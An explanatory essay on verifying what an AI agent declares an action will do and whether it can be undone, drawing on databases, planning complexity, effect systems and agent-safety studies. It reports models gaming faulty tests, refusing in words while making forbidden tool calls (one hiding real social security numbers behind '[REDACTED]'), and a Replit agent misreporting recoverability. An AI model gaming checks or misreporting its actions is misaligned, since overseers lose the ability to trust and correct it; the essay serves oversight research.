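# Checking what an automated agent says an action will do, and whether it can be undone, before it acts

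## What an agent declares before it acts, and what it means to check it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and the software around the model carries them out. Those actions can change things outside the conversation, such as files, bank balances, customer records and other people's inboxes. Many designs therefore have the agent, or whoever supplies the software it uses, state in advance what an action will do and whether it can be undone, so that a person or a program can decide whether to allow it. The statement helps only if it is true, and the difficulty is checking that without taking the agent's word for it.

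In an invented example, a company asks an agent to remove inactive accounts from its customer database. Before acting, the agent declares three steps, and the company's rules determine who approves each one.

| Step | Declared effect | Declared reversibility | Rule for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the inactive accounts | No change | Nothing to undo | Runs automatically |
| Delete the accounts | 412 records removed | "Restorable from backup" | Needs a person's approval |
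| Email the owners | 412 messages sent | Irreversible | Never on the agent's decision alone |

An *action* is one such step with its particular inputs, such as deleting these 412 accounts today rather than deleting accounts in general. Its *declared effects*, *D*, are the changes that the agent or a tool reports the action will make. Its *actual effects*, *A*, are the changes the action makes when it runs. Both are sets, and each member pairs a kind of change with the thing changed ("remove account 1007"), so anyone who has both sets can compare them item by item.

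The agent reaches the database indirectly, by calling a *tool*, a function such as `delete_accounts`. A *server* supplies the tool, and a *host*, the application that runs the agent, forwards the call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard for connecting these parts. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and consent, and the protocol's rules for tools recommend that a person always be able to refuse a call. The specification also warns that tools amount to arbitrary code execution, and that hosts should distrust a server's description of its tools unless they trust the server.

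### Two ways for a declaration to be wrong

Suppose the person approves the deletion, and the database also removes 9,000 invoices because it links invoices to accounts. The lost invoices are in A but not in D, so they are *undeclared effects*. Or suppose that 15 owners log in between the count and the deletion, and the tool skips their accounts. Then D contains 15 removals that never happen, which one might call *overdeclared effects*.

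Undeclared effects are usually the dangerous kind, because the approver agreed to D and nobody ever looked at the invoices. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, put the requirement into a formal model of permissions. They write Req(a) for the effects that action *a* requests, as verified by a monitor outside the agent's control, and Eff(S, a) for the effects it produces when it runs in state S. If P is the authority now active and B is the ceiling that the user fixed at the start, then the user is safe from effects beyond the ceiling when

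Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

holds for every action that the monitor admits, and no effect bypasses the monitor. The proof takes a line or two. The hard part is the leftmost link, which Zhang and Zhang treat as an obligation that the monitor has to meet, since a changed tool can do more than its call suggests. In the notation of the example the link reads A ⊆ D, with the difference that Req(a) is a verified set and D may be no more than the agent's say-so.

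An agent can easily satisfy A ⊆ D by declaring that it may change anything in the database. That declaration is never wrong, but it gives the approver no information. Overdeclaration also tires people with prompts about changes that will not happen. Zhang and Zhang count this consent fatigue as a drawback of very narrow permissions, and in March 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol reported that developers of autonomous agents already treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. Declarations made in good faith can be too broad as well. The analysis in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses a script's code to compute a set of effects meant to cover everything the script could do. For loops, that set may be wider than what the loop really does, because the analysis is designed not to miss anything.

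The ranking of the two errors has exceptions. For example, if the agent declares that it will take a fresh backup before deleting, and the backup silently fails, the effect missing from A is the one recovery depends on.

Comparing effects cannot show whether the table's claim "restorable from backup" is true. That claim could be false even if D equals A exactly, with 412 removals declared and 412 made.

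### What can be undone, by whom, and when

An effect is *restorable* if someone can put the earlier state back exactly. It is *compensable* if a further action can offset it at a known, limited cost, as a refund offsets a mistaken charge. It is *irreversible* if neither is possible, as when a stranger has read a confidential message.

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) draws a similar distinction for databases, between protected actions, which a system can and must undo if a transaction fails, and real actions, such as operating a cash dispenser, which nobody can undo. Once a transaction has gone through, Gray proposes correcting any mistake with another, which he calls a compensating transaction. For example, an underpaid worker gets a second payment. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) applies this idea to long jobs by splitting them into shorter transactions. The system guarantees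 that either all of them complete or compensating transactions amend the partial work.

However, compensation does not necessarily undo all of an action's effects. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, use the example of a customer who returns goods. The shop can refund the price or give store credit, but the sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list, and the shop has to decide what to do about each. Their method guarantees a consistent state, but not necessarily the state the shop would have been in without the sale. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible when no compensation exists or when the cost of compensation is prohibitive, so someone has to judge which costs are prohibitive.

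In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the party acting must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Deleting the 412 accounts could fail all three. A backup taken at 2 a.m. lacks any changes customers made at 9 a.m. The agent may have permission to delete records but not to load a backup, so recovery has to wait for an administrator. Waghmare and Sufi's five-level scale has a separate level for recovery that needs a human. And the emails tell 412 outsiders that their accounts are gone, so once they are sent, even reloading every record would not restore the earlier situation. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences because of cases like this, since reverting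 a local file does not retract a release.

Whether a call can be undone depends on the state of the system when it is made and on who has the authority to undo it, so it cannot be determined from the tool's name alone. For example, `delete_accounts` is harmless on a test copy, reversible by an administrator the morning after a good backup, and perhaps irreversible a month later, when the backup has expired. *POLAR* (2026), a system by Kang, Cho and colleagues, scores how far a sequence of tool calls can be reversed, and its scores take such conditions into account. A call with an exact inverse receives a full weight *w*, and a call with a compensating action receives *w* × (1 − loss). If reversal depends on a condition, the call receives *w* when the condition holds in the recorded state of the system and zero when it does not.

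Waghmare and Sufi found the same thing in experiments with ordinary software. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in some combinations of browser and text editor but lost it in others. The documented way to undo a commit in Git, the version-control program, worked for ordinary commits but lost part of the saved state when a merge was pending. Names can also mislead in another way. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a function's effects can change after a service update while its name stays the same, and that the same external change can be made through an API call, a shell command or a browser.

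### Approval tiers, and why severity is a separate matter

An *approval tier* is the rule for who authorizes a step. A step may run automatically, only after a person approves the agent's proposal, or only when a person expressly orders it. The tier usually follows from the declaration, so an error in D carries over to the tier. If the agent had described the deletion as another count, the deletion would have run automatically.

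Reversibility alone cannot determine the tier. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a default policy that would let a restorable action run and notify someone afterwards. The company in the example sensibly requires approval anyway, because locking 412 customers out for a day harms them even if every record is restored. Waghmare and Sufi also note that compensable actions can do serious harm, use up time or affect people before any compensation arrives. A firm that pays its whole payroll into the wrong account may recover the money within a week, but by then some of its staff have missed their rent. Conversely, many irreversible actions are trivial, such as sending a colleague a message about lunch.

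### What makes a check independent

An *independent check* rests on evidence other than the agent's own statement, and its independence depends on who could have produced or altered that evidence. Zhang and Zhang observe that test results, error rates and execution histories often come from the same session that stands to gain authority from them. Their model lets such evidence shift authority within the user's limit but never raise that limit. A server's label on its own tool has a similar weakness. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers warn that a server can claim a tool is read-only and still use it to delete the user's files.

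*EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs a coding agent's commands and keeps the agent's claims separate from the evidence of what the commands did. Before each shell command, the model must declare one of seven kinds of act, three of them read-only, and give a reason. The program compares the agent's workspace files before and after the command and records the differences in a journal that the agent cannot edit. The researchers gave two models programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The models did so in 49 of 400 completed runs.

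The journal exposed the cheating in 44 of the 49 runs, but this 90% rate mostly reflects how frank the two models were. In all 44, human raters recognized the cheating from the agent's own stated reason, while the recorded effects contradicted the declared kind of act in only 3. That number is low partly because in 33 of the 49 runs, the agent tailored its code to the faulty test using file-editing tools for which the program itself assigns the kind of act, so the agent had made no typed claim that the effects could contradict.

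Evidence that does not depend on frankness can come from several places:

- Source code shows what a tool is able to do, provided the checker can get it and the server really runs that version.
- Fixed rules compare a call with patterns or with recorded facts about the tool. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) gives each tool an effect class (pure, read, write or destructive) and a list of what it reads and writes, from which a program can confirm that the agent read a record before changing it. Rules that look only at a command's text are weaker. Bobadilla and colleagues note that a command to delete a missing file changes nothing, while a Python script can write files without any telltale word.
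- Trial execution runs the action on a copy, or sends it through the real system with the final change withheld (a dry run); a host can also hold real effects back until someone approves them (staging).
- A second model can read the call and predict its effects. One of the methods against which *POLAR* compares itself gives a model the tool's name and arguments and asks for a single word, reversible or irreversible.
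- A person can inspect the call, the code or the database.

The last two are independent only to the extent that they examine something other than the declaration. An approver who reads "delete 412 accounts, restorable from backup" and clicks yes has made a decision without adding any evidence. *Cordon* (2026) states this limit generally. A checking mechanism M has access only to a projection, π_M, of what has happened. If history H breaks the rules, history H′ is valid, and π_M(H) = π_M(H′), then M cannot reliably decide whether to let the effect through. For example, a checker that has access to the deletion call but not the links between tables cannot distinguish a deletion that removes 9,000 invoices from one that removes none.

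### Checks before, during and after execution

A does not exist until the action runs, so a check made beforehand can only compare D with another *preview*, meaning any account of the action's effects that is produced before they happen. That preview may be wrong too.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) sorts 38 studies of agent safety by when the check takes place. Fifteen check a plan before any of it runs, which allows a bad plan to be rejected in time but requires the plan to be complete. Eight check each action when the agent proposes it, which suits agents that improvise but cannot cover steps they have yet to propose. Because this check happens during the task but before each step, it can still stop an email after an earlier deletion has gone wrong. Six examine the record after the task is over, which is too late to prevent harm. The other nine have no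 defined time for the check.

In the account example, a check before execution might read the code of `delete_accounts` and find the link to invoices. A check during execution might compare the number of records removed with 412 and hold the emails if the figures differ, though that comparison would miss the invoices. A check after execution might compare the whole database with the last backup and find that the invoices are missing.

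That late discovery is more useful when the action can be reversed. If the backup holds the invoices, an administrator can reload them that evening. For the emails, a late check can only establish what was sent and to whom. *When Agents Act Unwatched* concludes that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it deserves before it runs. The program that Bobadilla and colleagues built has the same limit. It can refuse a command in advance if the agent declares it read-only but its text contains an editing operation. It can get proof from the files themselves only after the command has changed them.

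Blocking unsafe actions one at a time may also not be enough to get the whole task done safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues report a study of customer-service-style transactions in which a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues say the result needs independent replication.

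## What theory says about predicting and reversing effects

A check made before an action runs has to predict what the action will do. To judge whether the action is reversible, it also has to predict whether later actions could undo the effects. How much it can establish depends on the information it has about the action. Planning researchers assume a complete description of every action, while researchers who analyze programs assume only the code. Software that calls somebody else's tool often has neither and must rely on the replies it receives.

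### Reversal with a full description of every action

Classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, offers the simplest case. A *state* is the set of facts that hold at one moment, and every fact outside the set is false. Each action *a* comes with three lists: the preconditions pre(a), which must all hold before the action can run, the facts add(a) that it makes true, and the facts del(a) that it makes false. Running *a* in state *s* produces the state

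a[s] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

which means taking the deleted facts out of *s* and then putting the added facts in. In this setting the declared effects are correct by assumption.

Suppose an agent moves the file draft.txt to final.txt, and the file system silently replaces whatever final.txt held before. The fact draft=X means that draft.txt holds text X, and the only possible texts are X, Y and Z. The move has the precondition draft=X. It adds final=X and deletes draft=X, final=Y and final=Z. (Deleting a fact that is already false changes nothing.) If the agent starts from {draft=X, final=Y}, the deletions leave an empty set and the addition turns it into {final=X}, so text Y is lost.

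*On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. An action *a* is reversible in a state *s* if some sequence of actions π leads back to *s* after the action, so that π[a[s]] = s. It is reversible in a set of states if such a sequence exists for each state in which the action can run, though the sequence may differ from state to state. It is *uniformly* reversible if a single sequence, the *reverse plan*, works for all of them. The file move has four possible starting states.

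| Before the move | After the move | What would restore the earlier state |
|---|---|---|
| {draft=X} | {final=X} | Move the file back |
| {draft=X, final=X} | {final=X} | Move the file back, then write X to final.txt |
| {draft=X, final=Y} | {final=X} | Move the file back, then write Y to final.txt |
| {draft=X, final=Z} | {final=X} | Move the file back, then write Z to final.txt |

The move is reversible from {draft=X}. It is reversible from all four states only if the agent also has actions that put each old text back into final.txt. It is never uniformly reversible, because all four starting states lead to {final=X}, and a fixed sequence of actions that starts there can end in only one of them. Morak and colleagues similarly argue in one of their proofs that once an action has merged two states into one, no single sequence can lead back to both.

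An agent could therefore declare the move reversible, be right by the weaker definition, and still leave nobody able to reverse it. That definition requires only that the right sequence of actions exists, not that anyone can identify it, and looking at the folder after the move will not help. Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008), in *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, distinguish undoing from ordinary planning on these grounds, because the goal is known in planning but the state an undo has to reach is generally unknown. The full record that Waghmare and Sufi require for exact restoration supplies that state.

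*Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring* (2004), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, Eiter, Erdem and Faber, allows reverse plans that work only if the state after the action meets a condition. No such condition could make the file move reversible, because the state afterwards is the same in all four cases. In the 2008 article, the condition may also concern the state before the action, for example that final.txt did not exist. Such a condition is useful only if someone checked it before the move.

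The designer can repair the tool by making it first copy the old final.txt to an unused path, so that the four outcomes differ and the later state contains the information an undo needs. Alternatively, the designer can require the caller to specify what the call will destroy. Morak and colleagues restate an earlier theorem by Chrpa and others, which guarantees that one reverse plan works wherever the action is applied if the action and the plan involve only parts of the state whose values the action's precondition fixes. A tool that replaces a file's whole text would meet this condition if it ran only when the caller supplied the exact old text along with the new one. Calling it again with the two texts swapped would then undo the replacement.

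Predicting an action's result and reversing the action are also separate problems. In an example from the 2004 paper, an agent throws a block from one place toward another, and the block may land anywhere. Carrying the block back to where it started always reverses the throw, because the call records the starting place and the landing place does not matter. The overwriting move, by contrast, has a perfectly predictable result but no uniform way to reverse it.

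### How hard it is to find a way back

Even with a perfect description, searching for a reverse plan can take impractically long. Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how their worst-case time or memory needs grow with input size. A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

In 2004, Eiter and colleagues studied how to reverse actions in a model that allows simultaneous actions and unpredictable outcomes. Checking whether a single action R reverses a given action is coNP-complete. The class coNP consists of problems in which a short counterexample proves a "no" answer. Here, the counterexample is a state and an outcome from which R does not lead back. Finding R is harder, because the searcher has to establish that some R exists with no counterexample. Problems of that form make up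 the class Σ₂ᵖ, and finding R is complete for it.

In a reverse plan of several steps, each step must also be possible in whatever state the previous steps produce. Checking such a plan is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Deciding whether one exists is Σ₃ᵖ-complete if its length may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, and it remains this hard even for plans of two steps. Eiter and colleagues again judged the problem intractable in general in their 2008 article.

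Deciding whether an action can be reversed is still hard in general, even when actions happen one at a time and have predictable outcomes. In *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020) showed that testing for reverse plans of polynomial length is harder than finding ordinary plans of polynomial length. With no limit on length, reversal is at least as hard as planning, which is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, but perhaps only in exponential time.

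The proof converts any planning problem into a question of whether an action can be undone. It adds a start action, which leads from a blank state to the planning problem's initial state, and an end action, which leads from any goal state back to the blank state. The start action is then reversible exactly when the planning problem has a solution, so a fast general test for reversibility would also be a fast general test for whether a plan exists.

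*Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) reports the exact classes from the 2020 work and adds results for actions with several possible outcomes. It distinguishes weak reversibility, where an attempt to undo such an action may succeed, from strong reversibility, where the attempt succeeds whatever the outcomes. An agent that says an action can be undone could mean either.

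| Model | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous actions, several outcomes (Eiter and colleagues, 2004) | Does this action, or this plan, reverse the given action? | coNP-complete for an action, Π₂ᵖ-complete for a plan |
| The same | Does a reverse action, or a reverse plan of polynomial length, exist? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete for an action, Σ₃ᵖ-complete for a plan |
| One outcome per action (Morak and colleagues, 2020, as reported by Med and colleagues) | Is the action reversible in every state that meets a given condition? | PSPACE-complete |
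| The same | Is it uniformly reversible in those states? | PSPACE-hard |
| Several outcomes (Med and colleagues, 2025) | Can a way back succeed? | PSPACE-complete |
| The same | Is a way back sure to succeed? | EXPTIME-complete |
| The same | Is one policy sure to succeed from every starting state? | EXPTIME-hard, and in NEXPTIME |
| Actions with parameters (Morak and colleagues, 2026) | Is the action reversible for a fixed set of objects? | EXPSPACE-complete |
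| The same | Is it reversible for every finite set of objects? | Undecidable |

EXPTIME and EXPSPACE are the classes of problems solvable with exponential time and exponential memory, and NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the current state alone. It can fail to undo an action when the paths back to two different starting states pass through the same intermediate state, because that state contains no record of which one to return to. The file move cannot be reversed for the same reason.

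"Undecidable" means that no algorithm answers the question correctly in every case. For actions with parameters, the problem is undecidable only because the condition on the states may be any first-order formula. Morak and colleagues show that when one reverse plan must work in all states, without any condition, the problem is again PSPACE-complete, and NP-complete for plans of polynomial length.

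All of these are worst cases, and Eiter and colleagues describe a way to avoid much of the computation when an action has to be undone. They do the most demanding part, building a library of reverse plans for common actions, before anything goes wrong. To undo a sequence, their simplest algorithm works backward from the last action. For each action, it looks for a library entry whose condition holds in the current state, appends that entry's steps to the plan and computes the resulting state. If an action has no usable entry, the algorithm reports that the library cannot reverse the sequence. The procedure takes polynomial time. Med and colleagues also point to work on cloud management in which such checks warned users about permanent changes.

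Checking a particular reverse plan is generally easier than finding one, so a host has reason to ask a tool for the steps of its undo rather than just the label "reversible". (The 2004 analysis found no such difference when actions run one at a time and the plan has a fixed maximum length.) But even a correct check of those steps can give the wrong result if the description of the action's effects is wrong. If the effects listed for `delete_accounts` leave out the invoices, a planner will prove that reloading the accounts restores the earlier state, but the proof won't hold for the real database.

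### Reading effects off the code

A checker that has the tool's source code could try to compute the effect lists itself. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a general limit on such attempts. If a property depends only on what programs compute, not on how they are written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has the property.

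Rice's theorem concerns the outputs of programs, and a short argument carries it over to effects such as deleting invoices. Take any program P and any input x, and build a new program with two steps:

```
run P on x, with all of P's effects suppressed
delete the invoices
```

For any program P and any input, it is possible to write a new program that simulates P on that input and deletes a set of invoices if and only if P eventually stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program deletes invoices could therefore also tell whether any program stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

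The theorem does not rule out exact answers about particular programs, and most people can see at a glance what a three-line script does. It also applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A checker could in principle try every possible memory configuration of a real computer, but the number of configurations doubles with each added bit, so this is impractical. More importantly, the theorem rules out only checkers that never miss a problem and never raise a false alarm.

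For each program, a *conservative* checker computes a set E that is certain to contain every effect the program could have, so A ⊆ E on every run. If E does not include deleting invoices, the program never deletes them. If E does include it, the program still might not delete any, in which case the warning is a false alarm.

Any conservative checker that always gives an answer raises false alarms about infinitely many programs. If there were only finitely many, its designers could list them as exceptions and the checker would be exact, which Rice's theorem rules out. The designers can still choose which programs trigger false alarms. A checker that warns about everything is safe but as useless as the agent that declares it may change anything in the database, so the challenge is to keep E small for the programs people actually write.

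*Effect systems*, which David Gifford and John Lucassen introduced in the 1980s, do this as part of a programming language's type checking. An ordinary type checker works out that an expression yields, say, a number. An effect system also works out what the expression may do along the way. Each basic operation has an effect signature, such as "reads accounts". Two steps in a row have the union of their effects. A function call has the effects of the function's body, and a conditional has the effects of both branches, since the checker generally cannot know which one will run. Consider a tool with two modes:

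```
if mode == "count":
    count(accounts)
else:
    delete(accounts)
```

The computed set E is {read accounts, delete accounts}. An agent that calls the tool in count mode deletes nothing, so a warning about deletion would be a false alarm for that call. The designer could avoid this by splitting the tool in two, which would make E exact for each half.

Effect systems can also enforce declarations. The programmer writes down a permitted set D for a function, and the compiler rejects the function unless E ⊆ D. Because A ⊆ E holds for every run, the result is

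A ⊆ E ⊆ D

and the function has no undeclared effects. This is the link between actual and verified effects that Zhang and Zhang leave as an obligation on the monitor. Java programmers know a small version of it from checked exceptions. A method must declare which of these errors it may pass on to its caller, and the compiler refuses to build the program if the method's code could pass on one that the declaration omits.

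The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the basic operations' signatures. In the invented example of the customer database, the code of `delete_accounts` may never mention invoices, because the rule that removes them is in the database. If the signature for the database's delete command covers only the table that the command names, then E omits the invoices and the compiler accepts a false declaration. For a tool that runs whatever text the agent sends, such as a command line, the only accurate signature is "any effect at all", so the checker has to analyze each command separately to predict its effects.

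### Tools that reveal only their replies

Much of what an agent does passes through services that other companies run. The agent's host sends a request to an airline or a bank and may not get a reply. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) ask what the host can guarantee then, even when every tool does what its provider intended.

Their main example is an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 EUR. To save time, it books the flight, which costs 900 EUR, at the same moment as the hotel, which costs 700 EUR. Each booking goes through, but together they cost 1,600 EUR, which is over the budget. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the user has already paid for the flight, which is non-refundable. Comparing declared and actual effects item by item would have found nothing wrong with either booking, because the error lies in their combination.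 The agent could have avoided it by getting both quotes before booking anything.

Trofimov and Novikov describe such cases with an *effect history*, which records events in the outside world separately from what the host observed of them. An attempted operation either has an external effect or does not, but the host may observe it as confirmed, failed or unknown. The history also records which effects depended on earlier ones, which compensating actions neutralized which effects, and whether the task ended in a *commit* (the host treats it as done) or an *abort* (the host calls it off). An effect survives if it happened and nothing neutralized it. An execution is safe if the surviving effects fit the way the task ended.

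Eight patterns, which the two researchers call anomalies, break this rule or risk breaking it.

| Family | Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain outcome | Duplicated effect | A payment goes through, the confirmation gets lost, and the agent pays again |
| Uncertain outcome | Missing effect | The agent assumes that an unconfirmed payment went through and closes the order, but no payment happened |
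| Uncertain outcome | Orphaned compensation | The agent issues a refund without knowing whether the payment ever happened |
| Workflow | Residue | The agent abandons the trip and the non-refundable ticket remains |
| Workflow | Premature effect | A job offer goes out before the approver has decided, and the approver then says no |
| Workflow | Contaminated effect | Invitations name a room that another branch of the same task had reserved and later gives up |
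| Interaction | Conflicting effects | Two coding agents start from the same version of a file and publish incompatible changes |
| Interaction | Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer, and the agent then withdraws the offer |

When a host does not know whether a payment went through, it can repeat the payment, carry on as if it had worked, or compensate for it. Each response can cause one of the three anomalies of uncertain outcome. Aborting without compensating risks leaving residue, and waiting avoids all of these errors but leaves the task unfinished. The first of four limits that Trofimov and Novikov derive is that, after an ambiguous call, a host cannot both settle the task and rule out these errors unless the tool offers an authoritative way to learn the outcome. That could be a page that reports the payment's status, a durable receipt, or a guarantee that a repeated request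 returns the original result instead of paying twice. In a classical database, an uncertain outcome is temporary because the participants run a recovery procedure together, but an outside payment service does not take part in one.

The host also cannot make irreversible effects at different providers happen as a single unit unless the providers support a two-stage procedure, in which each first promises to complete its part and then does so on a signal. Suppose the flight and the hotel are both non-refundable, and the agent's computer crashes after the agent has booked one of them. If the other booking then proves impossible, the host has to accept either an incomplete trip or a useless ticket.

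The two remaining limits involve outsiders. When independent agents make irreversible changes to the same thing, and the result depends on the order, nobody has a general method for repairing a conflict afterwards, so something has to order the changes beforehand. The other limit is that once an outsider has seen an effect and acted on it, withdrawing the effect does not undo what the outsider did. The only general remedy is to control who sees the effect before it is final, which is sometimes impossible. For example, an agent that negotiates for its user has to make an offer to learn how the other side will respond.

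A single label of "reversible" or "irreversible" does not give enough information for these guarantees. Trofimov and Novikov consider five properties of a tool: whether repeating a call is safe, whether an inverse exists, when its effects reach the outside world, whether the same call always has the same effect, and whether the order of calls matters. These properties vary independently. For example, calls that each add 1 to a counter can run in any order, but repeating one changes the total. Repeating a call that deletes a record is safe, but it matters whether the deletion comes before or after an update.

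Trofimov and Novikov present the four limits as consequences of their definitions and leave formal proofs to future work. There is little reason to doubt the limits on uncertain outcomes and on releasing several effects together, because they rest on well-established results about unreliable networks and distributed databases. The claim that the three families cover every loss of control the model can represent is a conjecture. The model excludes security violations, planning mistakes such as booking the wrong city, and tools wrongly declared reversible. It therefore describes what a host could guarantee if the declarations were true, but gives no method for checking them.

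### Estimates from experience, and the question of frequency

Some researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, have tried to estimate reversibility from experience. In 2017 Eysenbach and colleagues trained a second controller to return a simulated robot to its starting state, and stopped the robot whenever that controller's estimated chance of success fell too low. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been under a baseline such as doing nothing. It penalizes breaking a vase, for example, because no later action can restore it. Turner and colleagues then measured the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals, instead of which states it could reach. In 2021 Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a model to judge reversibility from the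 order in which events usually occur. These researchers tested their methods mainly in small simulated worlds and games.

We cannot learn from theory how often real systems run into these limits. A PSPACE-complete problem may be easy in nearly every case that arises in an office, and infinitely many false alarms may still affect only a tiny share of the programs people write. Trofimov and Novikov show that a lost confirmation can lead to a double payment, but not how many confirmations get lost. They counted the labels on 98,291 MCP tools but called none of the tools, so the count covers what servers declare, not what their tools do. Finding out how often an agent overwrites a file that nobody has copied, or cancels a booking and loses the money, requires examining real tools and running them.

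## When an agent's own report of effects can be believed

Suppose the agent in the invented example declares that it will remove 412 accounts but leaves out the 9,000 invoices. It may have no information about the database link between invoices and accounts. It may have read about the link but omitted the invoices because the form it fills in has no space for other tables. Or it may predict that the invoices will be lost but still answer "no" when asked directly, "Will anything else change?"

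Better information fixes the problem when an agent doesn't know an action's effects, and specific questions often fix it when the agent leaves some out. Neither fixes misreporting, because the agent that made the false report also answers the questions. The three problems are also hard to tell apart from outside. In 2025, a coding agent made by Replit wrongly told a user that a rollback could not recover a deleted database, and no one could tell from that statement alone whether the agent had information to the contrary.

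### How often words and tool calls disagree

A written refusal is a simple kind of declaration, since it implies that the agent will not take the action. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often models refuse in words but make the forbidden call anyway. They gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. For each field, they used seven requests for protected data and two for permitted data. They varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the wording of the request and whether a program monitored or blocked forbidden calls. They planned 17,496 runs, including three repetitions of each combination, and 17,420 gave usable data. They used fixed rules to identify forbidden calls and a pattern matcher to identify refusals in the final text.

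The table gives percentages of the runs in which the model sought protected data. The three numbers in each cell are for a neutral system prompt, one that stressed safety, and one that urged the model to use its tools.

| Model | No forbidden call | Written refusal together with a forbidden call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 / 95 / 74 | 2 / 1 / 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 / 73 / 16 | 21 / 7 / 28 |
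| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 / 57 / 24 | 4 / 5 / 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 / 38 / 50 | 4 / 7 / 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 / 64 / 25 | 8 / 6 / 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 / 60 / 15 | 7 / 4 / 8 |

Many numbers in the last column are small partly because the models often complied without refusing. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is more useful to someone who relies on refusals. When the prompt urged tool use, that share was 79.3% for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 refusals) and 7.2% for Claude. When the prompt stressed safety, the share ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek.

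Not all of these refusals were lies. The tools run before the model writes its final text, so a model may fetch patient records and then decline to hand them over. Its refusal is then accurate about what the user will get but misleading about what the agent did. Other cases are harder to excuse, such as the runs in which GPT-5.2 replaced social security numbers with "[REDACTED]" in its text while sending the real numbers to a tool.

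Claude's lead also reflects how rarely it used tools. Under the neutral prompt, it made no calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. Blocking forbidden calls did not measurably reduce the models' attempts to make them, though the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 percentage points. Blocking did reduce the share of runs in which personal data reached the model's text, by 6 to 31 percentage points under the neutral prompt.

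Two studies from October 2026 found similar gaps in models whose weights anyone can download. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared separate runs of the same request with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in plain chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools. The tool versions of the requests named specific tools, so wording may explain part of the difference. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave seven small models a tool that only reads web pages. A written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the calls they made for harmful requests. Training models to refuse in text reduced such calls in three of the cases where the model kept its ordinary tool use, but did not eliminate them.

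A host should therefore inspect the call itself rather than the text around it. However, all three studies are about refusals. None of them measured whether an agent that does not refuse lists the side effects correctly, which is what the person approving the account deletion needs to know.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies the most difficult form of misreporting. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A *predictor* takes the camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. A search procedure then tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people.

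Some action sequences look good on video because they put a fake diamond on the pedestal or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent, in some form, that the tampering will happen. It "knows" about the tampering in this sense, and the problem is to extract that knowledge.

The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that its answers will also be honest in cases too complicated for people to be sure.

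Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. They model both the predictor and the human as networks of variables linked by probabilities. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables, including those for events off camera, into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. In the database case, where the approver sees a log instead of a video, the two reporters would answer "What will be deleted?" as follows.

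| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| No table depends on the accounts | "Only accounts" | "Only accounts" |
| The log shows that invoices depend on the accounts | "Accounts and invoices" | "Accounts and invoices" |
| Invoices depend on the accounts, but the log does not show it | "Accounts and invoices" | "Only accounts" |

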